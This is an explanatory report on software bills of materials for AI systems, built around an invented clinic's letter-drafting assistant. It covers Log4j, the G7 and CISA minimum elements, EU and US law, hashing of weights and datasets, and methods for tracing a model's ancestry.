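# Software bills of materials for AI systems and the automated patching of their vulnerabilities

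## What a software bill of materials is, and what changes when the software contains a model

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. Developers write only part of most programs and take the rest from libraries, reusable pieces of code that other people publish. Those libraries in turn depend on other libraries. An SBOM records this tree, with a name, a version and a producer for each entry. *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Cybersecurity* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from fourteen other countries, compares an SBOM to a "list of ingredients". A hospital that learns of a flaw in a library needs to know which of its software contains that library, just as a food company that learns of a contaminated batch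 of flour needs to know which of its products contain it.

An SBOM can also list AI models and their datasets. Official documents call this an "SBOM for AI", one of the two main file formats calls it an "ML-BOM", and researchers call it an "AIBOM". This report uses AIBOM because it is the shortest.

### The Log4j flaw

People usually argue for keeping such lists by citing what happened with Log4j in December 2021. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record what they are doing. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Log4j, about a flaw that let an attacker run code on a victim's machine. Someone else made the flaw public before Apache released a fix. By then developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, and nobody had a list of which ones. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review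 of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the official US inquiry, one federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. Much of the early work everywhere was finding where Log4j was used, which would take a search of a few seconds with an SBOM for every product.

It is less clear how much SBOMs helped in practice during the response to Log4j. CISA wrote in 2025 that organisations with SBOMs reported a fairly straightforward response while others searched by hand, but it named none of these organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke in 2022 with groups representing SBOM users, and none reported using an SBOM to find a vulnerable copy of Log4j. The Board blamed inconsistent fields, missing version information and a lack of automation among SBOM recipients.

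Another, simpler reason was probably that Log4j usually arrived as a transitive dependency, meaning a library that another library had pulled in. The US minimum requirements of 2021 covered only top-level dependencies, as CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) notes in its list of changes, so an SBOM could meet them in full and still leave Log4j out. The 2026 revision covers every component at every depth, so that a recipient who does not find a component on the list can conclude that a new flaw in it does not affect them. This standard is hard to meet, because a single omission can make that conclusion wrong.

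Matching a flaw to a list also requires the list and the vulnerability database to use the same names. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers to publicly known vulnerabilities. The Log4j flaw is CVE-2021-44228. The component also needs an identifier, often a package URL, or purl, which is a line of text that gives a package's type, name and version. The purl for one vulnerable release of Log4j is `pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1`. A scanner can look up that purl in a vulnerability database without having to determine whether "Apache Log4j" and "log4j-core" refer to the same software.

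A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file's contents, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. By comparing hashes, the holder of an SBOM can check that a file on disk is the one listed in the SBOM, whatever its name.

A match does not prove that the product is at risk. The product may include the library without the vulnerable code, or may never call that code. Suppliers can issue a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which declares whether a known vulnerability affects a given product. Without such statements, a security team has to investigate every match itself.

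Official rules for these lists are recent, and rules for listing models are newer still. An executive order of May 2021 told the US Department of Commerce to define what an SBOM must contain. The department published *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) that July, five months before the Log4j vulnerability was disclosed. It listed seven data fields and did not mention models. The main file formats covered AI before governments did. CycloneDX added machine-learning fields in version 1.5 in June 2023, and OWASP, the security nonprofit that publishes the format, presented them as the ML-BOM. SPDX, the other widely used format, included AI and Dataset profiles, which are sets of fields for a particular use, in a release candidate in May 2023 and released the finished version 3.0 in April 2024. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries set out the idea in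 a concept paper in June 2025, according to BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a notice from the German agency. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) turned the concept into a voluntary list of minimum elements. When CISA and its partners replaced the 2021 list for general software in July 2026, they added no elements for AI and referred readers to the G7 document.

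### A clinic's letter-drafting assistant

An invented example helps distinguish the parts of an AI system. A clinic uses an AI assistant to draft letters. After an appointment, the clinic doctor types a few notes, the assistant turns them into a letter to the patient's family doctor, and the clinic doctor corrects and signs it.

It is built around a language model with 7 billion weights. Weights are the numbers a model applies to its input to produce its output, and they contain whatever the model has learned. To set them during training, a program feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. The clinic downloaded an open-weight base model rather than training one. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone have the weights, though not necessarily the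 data or code that produced them. Each weight takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so the model is 14 GB.

The base model writes fluent English but was not trained on the clinic's letters. The assistant's developers therefore fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, in this case 40,000 old letters. To save effort, they left the base model's 7 billion weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how the base model behaves. When the assistant runs, it uses the original base model files and the adapter together.

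The base model comes as three safetensors files and the adapter as a pickle file, a difference that will cause the clinic trouble. Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can call other code, so opening a stranger's pickle file can run the stranger's code. A safetensors file stores only the model's numbers and a short header with their names, types and layout.

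The system also includes ordinary software. PyTorch 2.5.1, an open-source library, does the arithmetic. An open-source inference server loads the weights, accepts the doctor's notes and returns the draft. A moderation service then checks the draft for unsuitable content before the doctor sees it. Another company hosts this service, and the clinic reaches it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

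| Part | What it consists of | In the running assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7 billion 16-bit weights, 14 GB, three safetensors files | Yes |
| Adapter | Extra weights in a pickle file | Yes |
| Fine-tuning set | 40,000 letters | No |
| PyTorch 2.5.1 | Open-source library | Yes |
| Inference server | Open-source program | Yes |
| Moderation service | Software and possibly models the clinic never sees | On the provider's machines |

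To run all this on a cheaper computer, the clinic could later quantise the base model, which means storing each weight at lower precision. At four bits per weight, the 14 GB shrink to roughly 3.5 GB, usually with a small loss of quality. The new file has a completely different hash, even though the two models behave almost alike. A quantised copy is one kind of derived model, a model made from another. Fine-tuning, merging (combining the weights of several models) and distillation (training a new model to imitate an older one's output) also produce derived models.

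### What a model changes

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an AIBOM with cryptographic signatures, rejects the view that AI is just another category of software that existing SBOM rules can handle. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group takes a middle position, that AI systems are software and ordinary SBOMs remain valid for them, but the AI elements have to be added. The clinic's table supports this position. Existing SBOM rules work for PyTorch and the inference server, since both have names, versions and maintainers, and a flaw in either can get a CVE and a patched release, like a flaw in Log4j. An ingredient list fits the other rows less well.

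Someone who receives ordinary software without a list of its components can often rebuild part of one. Safronov and colleagues describe tools that search compiled programs for embedded metadata, text and other traces that particular libraries leave behind. The base model's weights contain no such traces of its training data. An engineer can read the model's size and general architecture from the three safetensors files, but each training example changed a great many weights by a tiny amount, and nothing in the files links a weight to the examples that changed it. A tester can sometimes get a model to reproduce a passage it has memorised, which shows that the passage was in the training data. The same test can't establish that a passage was absent, which is what the holder of an inventory most often needs to know.

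Suppose a publisher withdraws a large web dataset because someone has planted harmful examples in it. The clinic cannot find out by studying its 14 GB whether the base model learned from that dataset. It has to rely on what the model's developer wrote down at the time, which today is mostly the model card, a descriptive document published alongside the model. Safronov and colleagues point out that model cards are self-reported and come with no check on the datasets they describe. Whoever trains a model therefore has to record its training data, because a customer or a scanner cannot reconstruct that record afterwards.

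The 40,000 letters used for fine-tuning raise a different problem because they are not in the product. Each program affected by the Log4j vulnerability contained a copy of Log4j that a thorough enough search would find. But the assistant would draft letters just as well if its developers deleted all 40,000. Under the definition in CISA's 2026 document, one component depends on another when it needs the other to operate. The fine-tuning set is therefore not a dependency, and an inventory that follows the definition strictly will leave it out.

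Yet a fault in the letters does reach the product. If a few hundred came from an old template with a wrong dosage, the adapter has learned from that template and may reproduce the error. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group allows for this by including "largely derived from" among the relationships between components, and by asking about datasets from the whole life of the model. An entry for a dataset is harder to fill in than one for a software library. The letters are confidential patient records, so a supplier selling the assistant to other clinics could hardly let them inspect the letters. It could offer a description and a hash, but the buyers would have to trust the description. Buyers are often even further removed from the data because, as Safronov and colleagues observe, one organisation may own the data, another train the model and a third run it.

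Responders to the Log4j flaw could tell what to fix. The vulnerable code was in one file, `JndiLookup.class`, part of a feature for looking up stored data that the project had accepted in 2013. Responders who could not upgrade straight away deleted that file as a stopgap. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a reviewer with the right experience could have spotted the problem by looking closely at the feature in 2013.

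Suppose the clinic's assistant, given notes about a child, occasionally writes an adult dose into the letter. The cause lies somewhere in how 7 billion weights and an adapter respond to certain notes, and a reviewer who opens the files sees only numbers. No line of code computes doses, and PyTorch does the same multiplications correctly whether the letter is right or wrong. The developers cannot delete the fault without deleting the adapter or the whole model. They can retrain, swap in other weights or put a check around the model, but none of these is like replacing a faulty line with a correct one. Confirming that the repair worked is also harder. After the Log4j upgrade, an administrator could look at the version number and compare the code. The clinic can only give the changed assistant more notes about children and read the letters, and it cannot test every possible note.

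## Deciding what the inventory must contain

Nobody can recover the clinic's training data from its model's weights, so someone has to decide in advance what to record. The main official list for AI is *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group drafted between August 2025 and February 2026 and published in May. It groups 50 elements, or pieces of information to record, into seven clusters. The list is voluntary, and the working group expects to revise it as the technology changes.

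### The seven clusters

Ten elements are metadata about the inventory itself. They record who wrote it, when, in which format and with which tool, and include a signature so that a recipient can detect later changes. The author need not be the product's maker. If a hospital scans a program it bought, the hospital is the inventory's author and the vendor is still the program's producer. Another element, the generation context, records whether the author worked from source code, during the build or from the finished product, because these methods can give different lists.

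Nine elements cover the system as a whole: its name, version, producer, last update, components, data flow, data usage, inputs and outputs, and intended application area. The clinic's moderation service would appear under data flow, where the working group's examples include the APIs of external services. Data usage covers whether anyone logs what users type or uses it to improve a model. An ordinary SBOM has no field for this, though it may be the most important entry for a clinic that sends drafts about patients to another company.

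The models cluster has 13 elements and the datasets cluster has 10. The working group lists them separately, but they are easier to judge side by side.

| Subject | Model elements | Dataset elements |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Model name | Dataset name |
| Look-up key | Model identifier | Dataset identifier |
| Version | Model version | None |
| Date | Model timestamp | None |
| Maker | Model producer | None (the creator is an example under provenance) |
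| Description | Model description, including known limitations and lineage | Dataset description; dataset content |
| Fingerprint | Model hash value | Dataset hash |
| Hash algorithm | Model hash algorithm | None |
| Make-up | Model properties; model input-output properties | Dataset statistical properties |
| How it came about | Model training properties | Dataset provenance; dataset dependency relationship |
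| Sensitivity | None | Dataset sensitivity |
| Licence | Model license | Dataset license |
| Further documents | Model external references | None |

The gaps in the right-hand column cause practical problems. Web datasets change over time, so an entry with no version or date could refer to any release. A hash is much less useful if the recipient has to guess which algorithm produced it. An author can fix both problems with almost no effort by recording the version and the algorithm anyway.

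The list also has no model element for a model's training datasets. The clinic's base model and adapter were trained on different data, and an inventory could name both models and every dataset without showing which datasets trained which model. An inventory author can record the link with the "largely derived from" relationship in the metadata cluster, although the working group defines that relationship for software components. The same relationship is a good way to record that one model was derived from another, because a scanner may miss that fact if it appears only in the model description.

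The infrastructure cluster has only two elements, one for the software needed to deliver and run the system and one for a link to a hardware inventory, if there is one. It overlaps with the system cluster, which also covers software dependencies and frameworks, so two producers could list PyTorch under different clusters. Four security elements cover the controls in place, any certifications, a link to the producer's security contact file, and a link to where the producer publishes known vulnerabilities. The final two elements are performance indicators, one for security metrics such as resistance to manipulation and one for operational figures such as uptime and response time. Uptime fits poorly in an inventory because it changes daily even when the components stay the same.

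### Agents, prompts and tools

The working group considered an element for a system's autonomy, meaning how far it makes decisions by itself. Its members agreed that this could help assess the damage from a compromise, but they left it out because jurisdictions may handle autonomy differently, for instance through safety rules. At the clinic, a doctor currently corrects and signs each letter. If the assistant sent letters by itself, it would be far more dangerous when it went wrong, yet its inventory could look almost the same.

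Prompts have no element either. A system prompt is an instruction that a program places before the user's input. Suppose the clinic's system prompt tells the model to copy doses from the notes unchanged. Deleting that instruction could alter the letters more than a PyTorch upgrade would, yet every hash in the inventory would stay the same. Tools, which are outside programs a model can call, could go under system components, data flow or infrastructure software, but no element records what a tool has permission to do.

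A longer list would solve only part of this. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) point out that some agents start when needed, act with authority delegated by a user, call outside services and then cease to exist. An inventory can show what such a system consists of, but not what it is doing at a given moment. They would still list the software that runs agents and connects them to tools. A producer can also store the prompt as a versioned, hashed file and list each tool's permissions beside its name.

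### The general minimum elements of July 2026

The G7 elements supplement an ordinary SBOM. The current standard for an ordinary SBOM is the list of 17 data fields that CISA and its partners published on 29 July 2026. Nine fields describe the SBOM itself, much as the G7 metadata do, and eight describe each component: name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash value, hash algorithm and dependency relationship. Producers should issue a new SBOM with every release. If a field is empty, the author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. A recipient may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data.

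CISA and its partners apply these fields to AI software without adding any for AI. It is unclear whether the fields cover the weights, because an SBOM "may exclude non-code files". On a literal reading, the producer could omit the base model's safetensors files, which hold no instructions, but would have to list the adapter, because a pickle file does hold instructions. The inventory would then include a small adjustment to the model but not the model itself. The hash field is also geared to code, since CISA defines it for an "executable" artifact.

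Other parts of the text support including the weights. CISA lists AI systems among its examples of components. An SBOM should cover every component the software needs to operate, and the assistant cannot work without its base model. CISA also wants recipients to be able to rely on a component's absence from the list, so a clinic that heard of a sabotaged model and found no models in its SBOM would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that it was safe. Friedman and Leiserson recall that CISA wrote in 2023 that SBOMs should capture AI models and their dependencies, including data.

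The weights belong in the SBOM on any sensible reading, though a producer could argue otherwise. A producer can omit the fine-tuning letters and still meet the 2026 minimum elements, because the letters are not a dependency under CISA's definition. A buyer who asks only for an SBOM that meets those elements may receive one with no training data and possibly no weights, so the request should name both.

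The two official lists also differ on how many producers a component can have. CISA wants exactly one for each component, while the G7 list allows several for a model, such as the company that trained it and the company that fine-tuned it. Listing the base model and the adapter as separate components satisfies both.

### What the law requires in late 2026

No general EU or US law in force requires an AIBOM by name, though several require parts of one.

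The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for products that contain software. Manufacturers must draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, covering at least the top-level dependencies. The reference page *Software bill of materials (SBOM)* explains that they don't have to publish it, but they must give it to market surveillance authorities that make a reasoned request. Most obligations begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), although the duty to report vulnerabilities started in September 2026. The CRA exempts medical devices, which have their own EU regulation.

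Weights are as hard to place under the CRA as they are in the CISA list. The Act defines software as the part of an electronic system that "consists of computer code", and the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) repeat this wording. A manufacturer could meet a duty to list top-level code by naming the inference server and PyTorch without mentioning the model. The FAQs also exclude cloud services that someone other than the product's manufacturer designed and developed, and the clinic's moderation service seems to be one of these.

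The European Commission may clarify some of this. According to the minutes of its *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), held in June, it hoped to adopt guidance by the end of 2026 on how the CRA and the EU AI Act fit together. When experts asked about a possible further legal act on SBOMs, the Commission answered that SBOMs serve only for handling vulnerabilities under the CRA, and it announced no such act.

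The AI Act requires much of the information in an AIBOM, though not an AIBOM itself. Providers of high-risk AI systems must keep technical documentation which, in Friedman and Leiserson's summary, covers the architecture, software components, training methods, datasets, data provenance and tests. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates, according to the trade association Leaseurope, are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. A tool that only drafts letters is probably not high-risk. One that checked doses might count as a medical device, which could make it high-risk.

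Article 53 of the AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the clinic's base model, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This duty took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the postponement applies to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which is separate from this duty. Wondrasek's *EU AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act Supply Chain Obligations Explained* advises buyers to ask their AI vendors for the summary. The summary is useful, but it may name a web dataset without identifying the release, so it cannot replace an inventory entry that records the dataset's version and hash.

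Version 2.0 of the technical guidelines from CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, explicitly covers AIBOMs, along with inventories of software, hardware and cryptography. CISA cites the guidelines. Because they are guidelines, a supplier to Indian customers should check whether a contract or sector regulator has made them binding.

In the United States, the general pressure to supply SBOMs has eased. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) reports that the White House budget office had told federal agencies to collect security attestations and, where appropriate, SBOMs from software suppliers. In January 2026 the office rescinded those instructions and left agencies to judge the risk themselves. Medical devices are the exception, because since March 2023 makers of "cyber devices" have had to include an SBOM when they apply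 to the Food and Drug Administration, which may refuse an application if the SBOM is deficient. This requirement covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software but does not mention model weights or datasets.

Newer procurement rules do address language models. On 19 October 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, introduced a contract clause for models that process government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the clause's main duties, which are for contractors to vet their subcontractors, report material violations within 72 hours, and supply documentation where compliance depends on how the model is set up. None of these duties requires contractors to list components. The clause also defines open-weight models, a category that fits the clinic's base model.

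Congress came closer to an AIBOM rule for defence. *House lawmakers to mark up major defense policy bill* (Friedman, 2025) reported that the House draft of the 2026 defence authorisation act required an SBOM for AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, includes an assessment framework for AI models and procurement guidelines among the most notable AI requirements of the act as passed, but not an AIBOM. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported that senators proposed reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors in October 2026, which would be binding only if enacted.

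### Should AIBOMs be compulsory?

Friedman and Leiserson want governments to require AIBOMs eventually, but not yet. They favor a requirement partly because a supplier that already has an inventory can quickly tell whether a new vulnerability affects it, and because a vendor that has to know where its models and data came from has a reason to avoid bad sources.

The proposal would first require vendors to keep an inventory and answer questions about it, but not to hand it over. The payment card industry already has such a rule for software. Meanwhile, a working group of developers, customers, researchers and officials would agree on a short list of fields. Contracts would require the AIBOM itself only after that list was complete. The proposal's sample legislation gives an official 540 days to finish the list and another 180 to start adding it to procurement rules.

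They do not think the G7 list can do this job. They argue, fairly, that some of its elements are too open-ended, and that two vendors could fill in "security controls" in ways that no program could compare. Their argument that a voluntary list cannot serve as a baseline is less convincing, because organisations can use the general SBOM elements of 2026 as a baseline even though those create no requirements either.

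The memo's own list has 21 fields. It includes the dataset version or date, which the G7 list lacks, and it records a model's supplier separately from its original developer. This would help the clinic if it had downloaded a stranger's copy of its base model, because the original developer's name alone would not show where the copy came from.

Trade secrecy is the most obvious objection. Friedman and Leiserson concede that many of the largest commercial models come from developers who treat training data and lineage as secrets. The fields for data origin, lineage and country of origin, which often matter for security, will therefore frequently be blank for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields and have vendors state that the information is missing. That is honest, but a clinic still could not find out whether a withdrawn dataset was used to train its model.

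A US rule on connected vehicles offers a possible compromise. The Commerce Department first proposed that importers and manufacturers file an SBOM or a hardware list each year. According to Morgan Lewis, after comments about how sensitive the information was, the department instead asked them to certify that they had checked their supply chain and to keep the evidence for inspection. Concerns about confidentiality justify limiting access to an inventory rather than not keeping one.

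Cost is harder to judge, because Friedman and Leiserson give no figures. They expect that a mandate without agreed fields would waste money, because vendors would prepare a different list for each customer and customers would struggle to process what they received. This supports agreeing on the fields before imposing a mandate more than it counts against AIBOMs.

Another objection is that nobody will use the lists. The official Log4j inquiry heard from no one who had used an SBOM to find the flaw, and the organisations that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, surveyed about SBOMs in 2026 mainly asked for guidance. The memo accepts that AIBOMs do not by themselves make customers much safer, and the G7 agencies write that an inventory has to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. The objection is strongest against entries that nobody will look up, such as the average and median of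 a dataset, and much weaker against names, versions, hashes and lineage, which a responder needs on the first day of an incident.

### Choosing entries for the clinic's assistant

Suppose the assistant's developers start selling it to other clinics. The developers are then the producer, the first clinic is the deployer, and a second clinic is a prospective buyer. If the developers sell it in the EU as installed software, and it is not a medical device, they will need a CRA-compliant SBOM from December 2027. The CRA puts that duty on manufacturers, so anything more that the two clinics receive depends on their contracts. The clinics could use the memo's sample wording, which requires a contractor to keep an inventory good enough to assess newly found risks in software, models or data promptly.

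| Part | Producer: what to record | Deployer: what to keep or check | Buyer: what to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch and inference server | Every dependency at every depth, with version, purl and hash | The SBOM for the installed release, replaced at each update | An SBOM that meets the 2026 general elements |
| Base model | Name, version, supplier, original developer and a hash for each file | Whether the three files match the hashes | An explicit promise to list weights, whatever "non-code" means |
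| Adapter | A separate entry with its hash, file format, base model and training data | Whether the file matches, and that it is a pickle file | The same entry, before installation |
| 40,000 letters | Description, date, hash, hash algorithm and sensitivity | A record of which letters it supplied | The description and hash, but not the letters |
| Base model's training data | A link to the public summary, with gaps marked "unknown" or "withheld" | The same record, for use if someone withdraws a dataset | The list of gaps, early enough to walk away |
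| Moderation service | Provider, API and the data it receives | The provider's terms on logging and reuse | Notice when the provider or its models change |
| System prompt and tools | Prompt version and hash; each tool's permissions | Any local changes | Whether the assistant can act without a doctor's approval |
| Uptime and response time | Nothing, unless a contract requires it | Its own monitoring records | A term in the service contract |

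## Identifying the weights and the datasets

A name and a version number are enough to identify PyTorch 2.5.1 because its maintainers don't change a numbered release after publishing it. For the clinic's base model and letters, the inventory needs identifiers derived from their contents, because a developer can replace a model's files without changing its name, and a web dataset can change even when nobody is maintaining it.

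### Fixing the identity of the base model

Suppose the clinic downloaded its base model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, where an invented developer called Example Lab keeps the three safetensors files in a repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. The inventory author first computes a hash of each file. SHA-256, the usual algorithm, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. On a Linux machine one command does this for all three files and saves the results as a list:

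```
sha256sum model-*.safetensors > weights.sha256
```

The list has three lines, shown here with invented and shortened hashes:

```
7c41…e09a  model-00001-of-00003.safetensors
b25f…1d33  model-00002-of-00003.safetensors
09ae…84c7  model-00003-of-00003.safetensors
```

The author then hashes the list itself with `sha256sum weights.sha256`. The result is a root hash, a single value for the whole model that changes if any of the three files changes. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, recommends the same two levels of hashing. Other documents can refer to the model by its root hash, while the separate file hashes let a user check only the files the system loads.

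The download also contains a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model works with. A change to either could alter the clinic's letters without changing any of the three weight files, so the author should hash them too and say which files the root hash covers.

The next identifier is the repository commit. Git, the version-control system behind Hugging Face repositories, gives each commit, or saved change, a 40-character hash. For very large files, Git stores only a small pointer containing the file's SHA-256 hash, so the commit identifies the weights indirectly. Someone who copies the repository without fetching the large files has only the pointers on disk and may hash those by mistake. IBM's *signature verification* instructions for its own models tell users to fetch the weight files before checking anything.

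Finally, the package URL shows where the model came from. The purl became a formal standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *ECMA 427* (2025). For a Hugging Face model the version part is the commit:

`pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-7b@3f9c1a7e5b2d4c6f8a0e1b3d5c7f9a2b4d6e8f01`

If someone copies the whole repository to another account, the copy has a new purl but the same file hashes. A clinic therefore needs to record the purl to know whose copy it installed, and the hashes to recognize that the two models are identical.

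### Different hashes, same flaws

Comparing hashes shows only whether two files are identical, but someone who hears that the base model has a planted flaw wants to know whether their own model could have it too.

| Change to the base model | File hashes | Commit | Could a flaw in the original remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone corrects a typo in the readme | Same | Different | Yes, the weights are the same |
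| Someone re-saves the three files as two | Different | Different | Yes, every number is the same |
| Someone quantises the weights to four bits | Different | Different | Very likely |
| Someone merges the model with another | Different | Different | Possibly, in weakened form |
| The clinic trains an adapter and leaves the base alone | Same | Same | Yes, unless the adapter happens to mask it |

The clearest case is re-saving a model, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but produces files that match none of the hashes in the old inventory. Hashing the numbers in each layer, rather than the files that store them, would solve this, but it would not help with a quantised copy, because quantisation changes the numbers.

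So the author has to record lineage separately. An entry for the quantised copy should give the parent's purl and root hash, the operation, the tool and its version, and the precision. An entry for a merge needs the same for every parent, plus the proportions.

Most developers record much less. Hugging Face has a field for a model's parent, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier survey's finding that more than 60% of the models there document no parent. A responder may therefore have to work out a model's ancestry from the model itself.

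### Testing ancestry from the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so they still closely resemble the parent model's. Two models that started from different random values have nearly unrelated weights, even if they share a design and much of their training data.

modelDNA, the program that Bin Adil and Aamir wrote, uses this. It reads 100 to 300 MB of a model with 7 billion weights, choosing the positions by each layer's role and place, so that it samples two models of the same shape at the same points. It then computes the cosine similarity of the samples, which is close to 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A four-bit copy of the open model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The program combines this score with three other comparisons into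 a probability.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on models whose makers had documented the parent. It picked the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 derived models in the scored set, and did not report any of the 107 unrelated pairs as related. These results are good, but the test was small, and 13 out of 13 is still compatible with a true miss rate of around 20%.

A miss is also the error that matters most here. Bin Adil and Aamir set the thresholds for disputes about copying, where a false accusation does the most harm, so they accepted missing some real descendants. For a clinic looking for a flaw, investigating a few unrelated models does little harm, but treating "no match" as an all-clear could do serious harm. For example, modelDNA reported no match for SOLAR-10.7B, a known descendant that was tested but left out of the scored set, because its makers had extended a 32-layer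 model to 48 layers and the layer counts differed.

Other tests work better on rebuilt models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. It also describes a version of the test that finds related parts of models, and uses it to trace how Meta cut down Llama 3.1-8B to make the starting point for Llama 3.2-3B.

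Merged models have several parents, and here a little algebra goes surprisingly far. The common merging methods produce something close to a weighted average. If *y* is the sample of weights from the merged model and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the samples from its parents, then

*y* ≈ *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + …, where the *α*s add up to 1.

The *α*s are the proportions of the merge. Solving for them directly gives nonsense, because parents that share a base are almost identical and many different proportions fit about equally well. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore subtract the shared base, *x*₀, from everything:

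*y* − *x*₀ ≈ *α*₁(*x*₁ − *x*₀) + *α*₂(*x*₂ − *x*₀) + …

Only what each parent learned in fine-tuning remains, and those differences are usually distinct enough to separate. For a model called Monarch-7B, whose maker had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But it needs the right list of candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent of another model off the list, the method gave a grandparent a share of 0.44, which reflects distant ancestry rather than the proportions used in the merge. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) takes a statistical approach to the same problem and returns a set of ancestors that should include all the true ones at a chosen confidence level.

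Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, because the distilled model shares none of the original's weights, though it may well have inherited the original's undesirable behaviours. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also rearrange its weights without changing what it does, which defeats direct comparison. *SELF* (2025) bases its test on mathematical properties of the weights that are meant to survive such rearrangement, and reports that the test still works after quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that published attacks have broken fingerprints once thought robust.

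### Testing ancestry by asking questions

A tester who can't access the weights can still compare the models' answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to a suspect model and a possible parent. They avoid prompts like "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue the same way. The similarity score *μ* is the share of prompts on which both models produce the same next token (a word or piece of a word).

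A score of, say, 0.4 means little alone, so they also compare the suspect with control models that are not its ancestors. They report a parent only if its score exceeds every control's by more than chance would explain, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 5 to 10% of the relationships the test reported were false (a precision of 90 to 95%), and it missed 10 to 20% of the real ones (a recall of 80 to 90%). The largest of these models had 4 billion weights, a little over half the size of the clinic's. Derived models made up most of both test collections, so a larger share of the reported matches would be false in a collection where few models descend from the suspected parent.

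Nikolić and colleagues identify similar training material as a source of error. Two medical models may answer alike for this reason, so the control models should include other medical models. The test also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it. *Stemma* (2026) adds that signals taken from particular responses can shift with the prompting and with how a company deploys a model, and proposes sorting outputs into a fixed set of decisions to reduce the effect.

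The developer of an open model can also test whether a hosted model, or even a piece of text, comes from a particular training run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes the test, which relies on later training examples partly overwriting the traces of earlier ones. It requires the order of the training examples, which only the developer knows. A clinic therefore could not run the test itself, but it could ask the developer to, which is another reason for developers to record the training order.

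These tests are for finding descendants that nobody recorded, and none is accurate enough to replace an inventory entry that names the parent.

### Models nobody outside can hash

For its hosted moderation service, the clinic can record the provider, the API address, the settings, the dates of use, and the exact model name and version in each response, if the provider includes them. If the provider offers dated versions, the clinic should request one rather than a name like "latest", which the provider can switch to a new model at any time.

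The contract could also require the provider to state a hash of its weights and report when the hash changes. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so secrecy is a weak reason to refuse. The clinic could not check the hash, but a new one would show that the model had changed, and a provider that repeated the old one after a change would be making a false statement.

As a cruder check, the clinic could send the same 200 invented drafts every week and record the verdicts. Some services vary a little from run to run, so one changed verdict doesn't show that the model has changed, but a jump from two changes a week to thirty would be a good reason to call the provider. The ancestry test of Nikolić and colleagues would probably not work here, because it needs the model's next word and a moderation service returns only a verdict.

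None of this ties a particular answer to a particular set of weights. Sharif writes in an Internet-Draft (a working proposal for an internet standard) that no production system signs its outputs in a way that would establish that link. If a harmful answer gets through, the clinic can show only which version the provider named that day.

### Snapshots and hash trees

Datasets need the same treatment. Ideally, the publisher releases a snapshot, a complete copy that is never edited. The inventory entry gives the snapshot's name, version, date and hash, and any correction becomes a new snapshot with a new entry. Some publishers also use the hash as the dataset's address. *ScatSpotter* (2024), which describes a collection of photographs of dog droppings, explains that an address made from the contents cannot later lead to different files, as an ordinary web address can.

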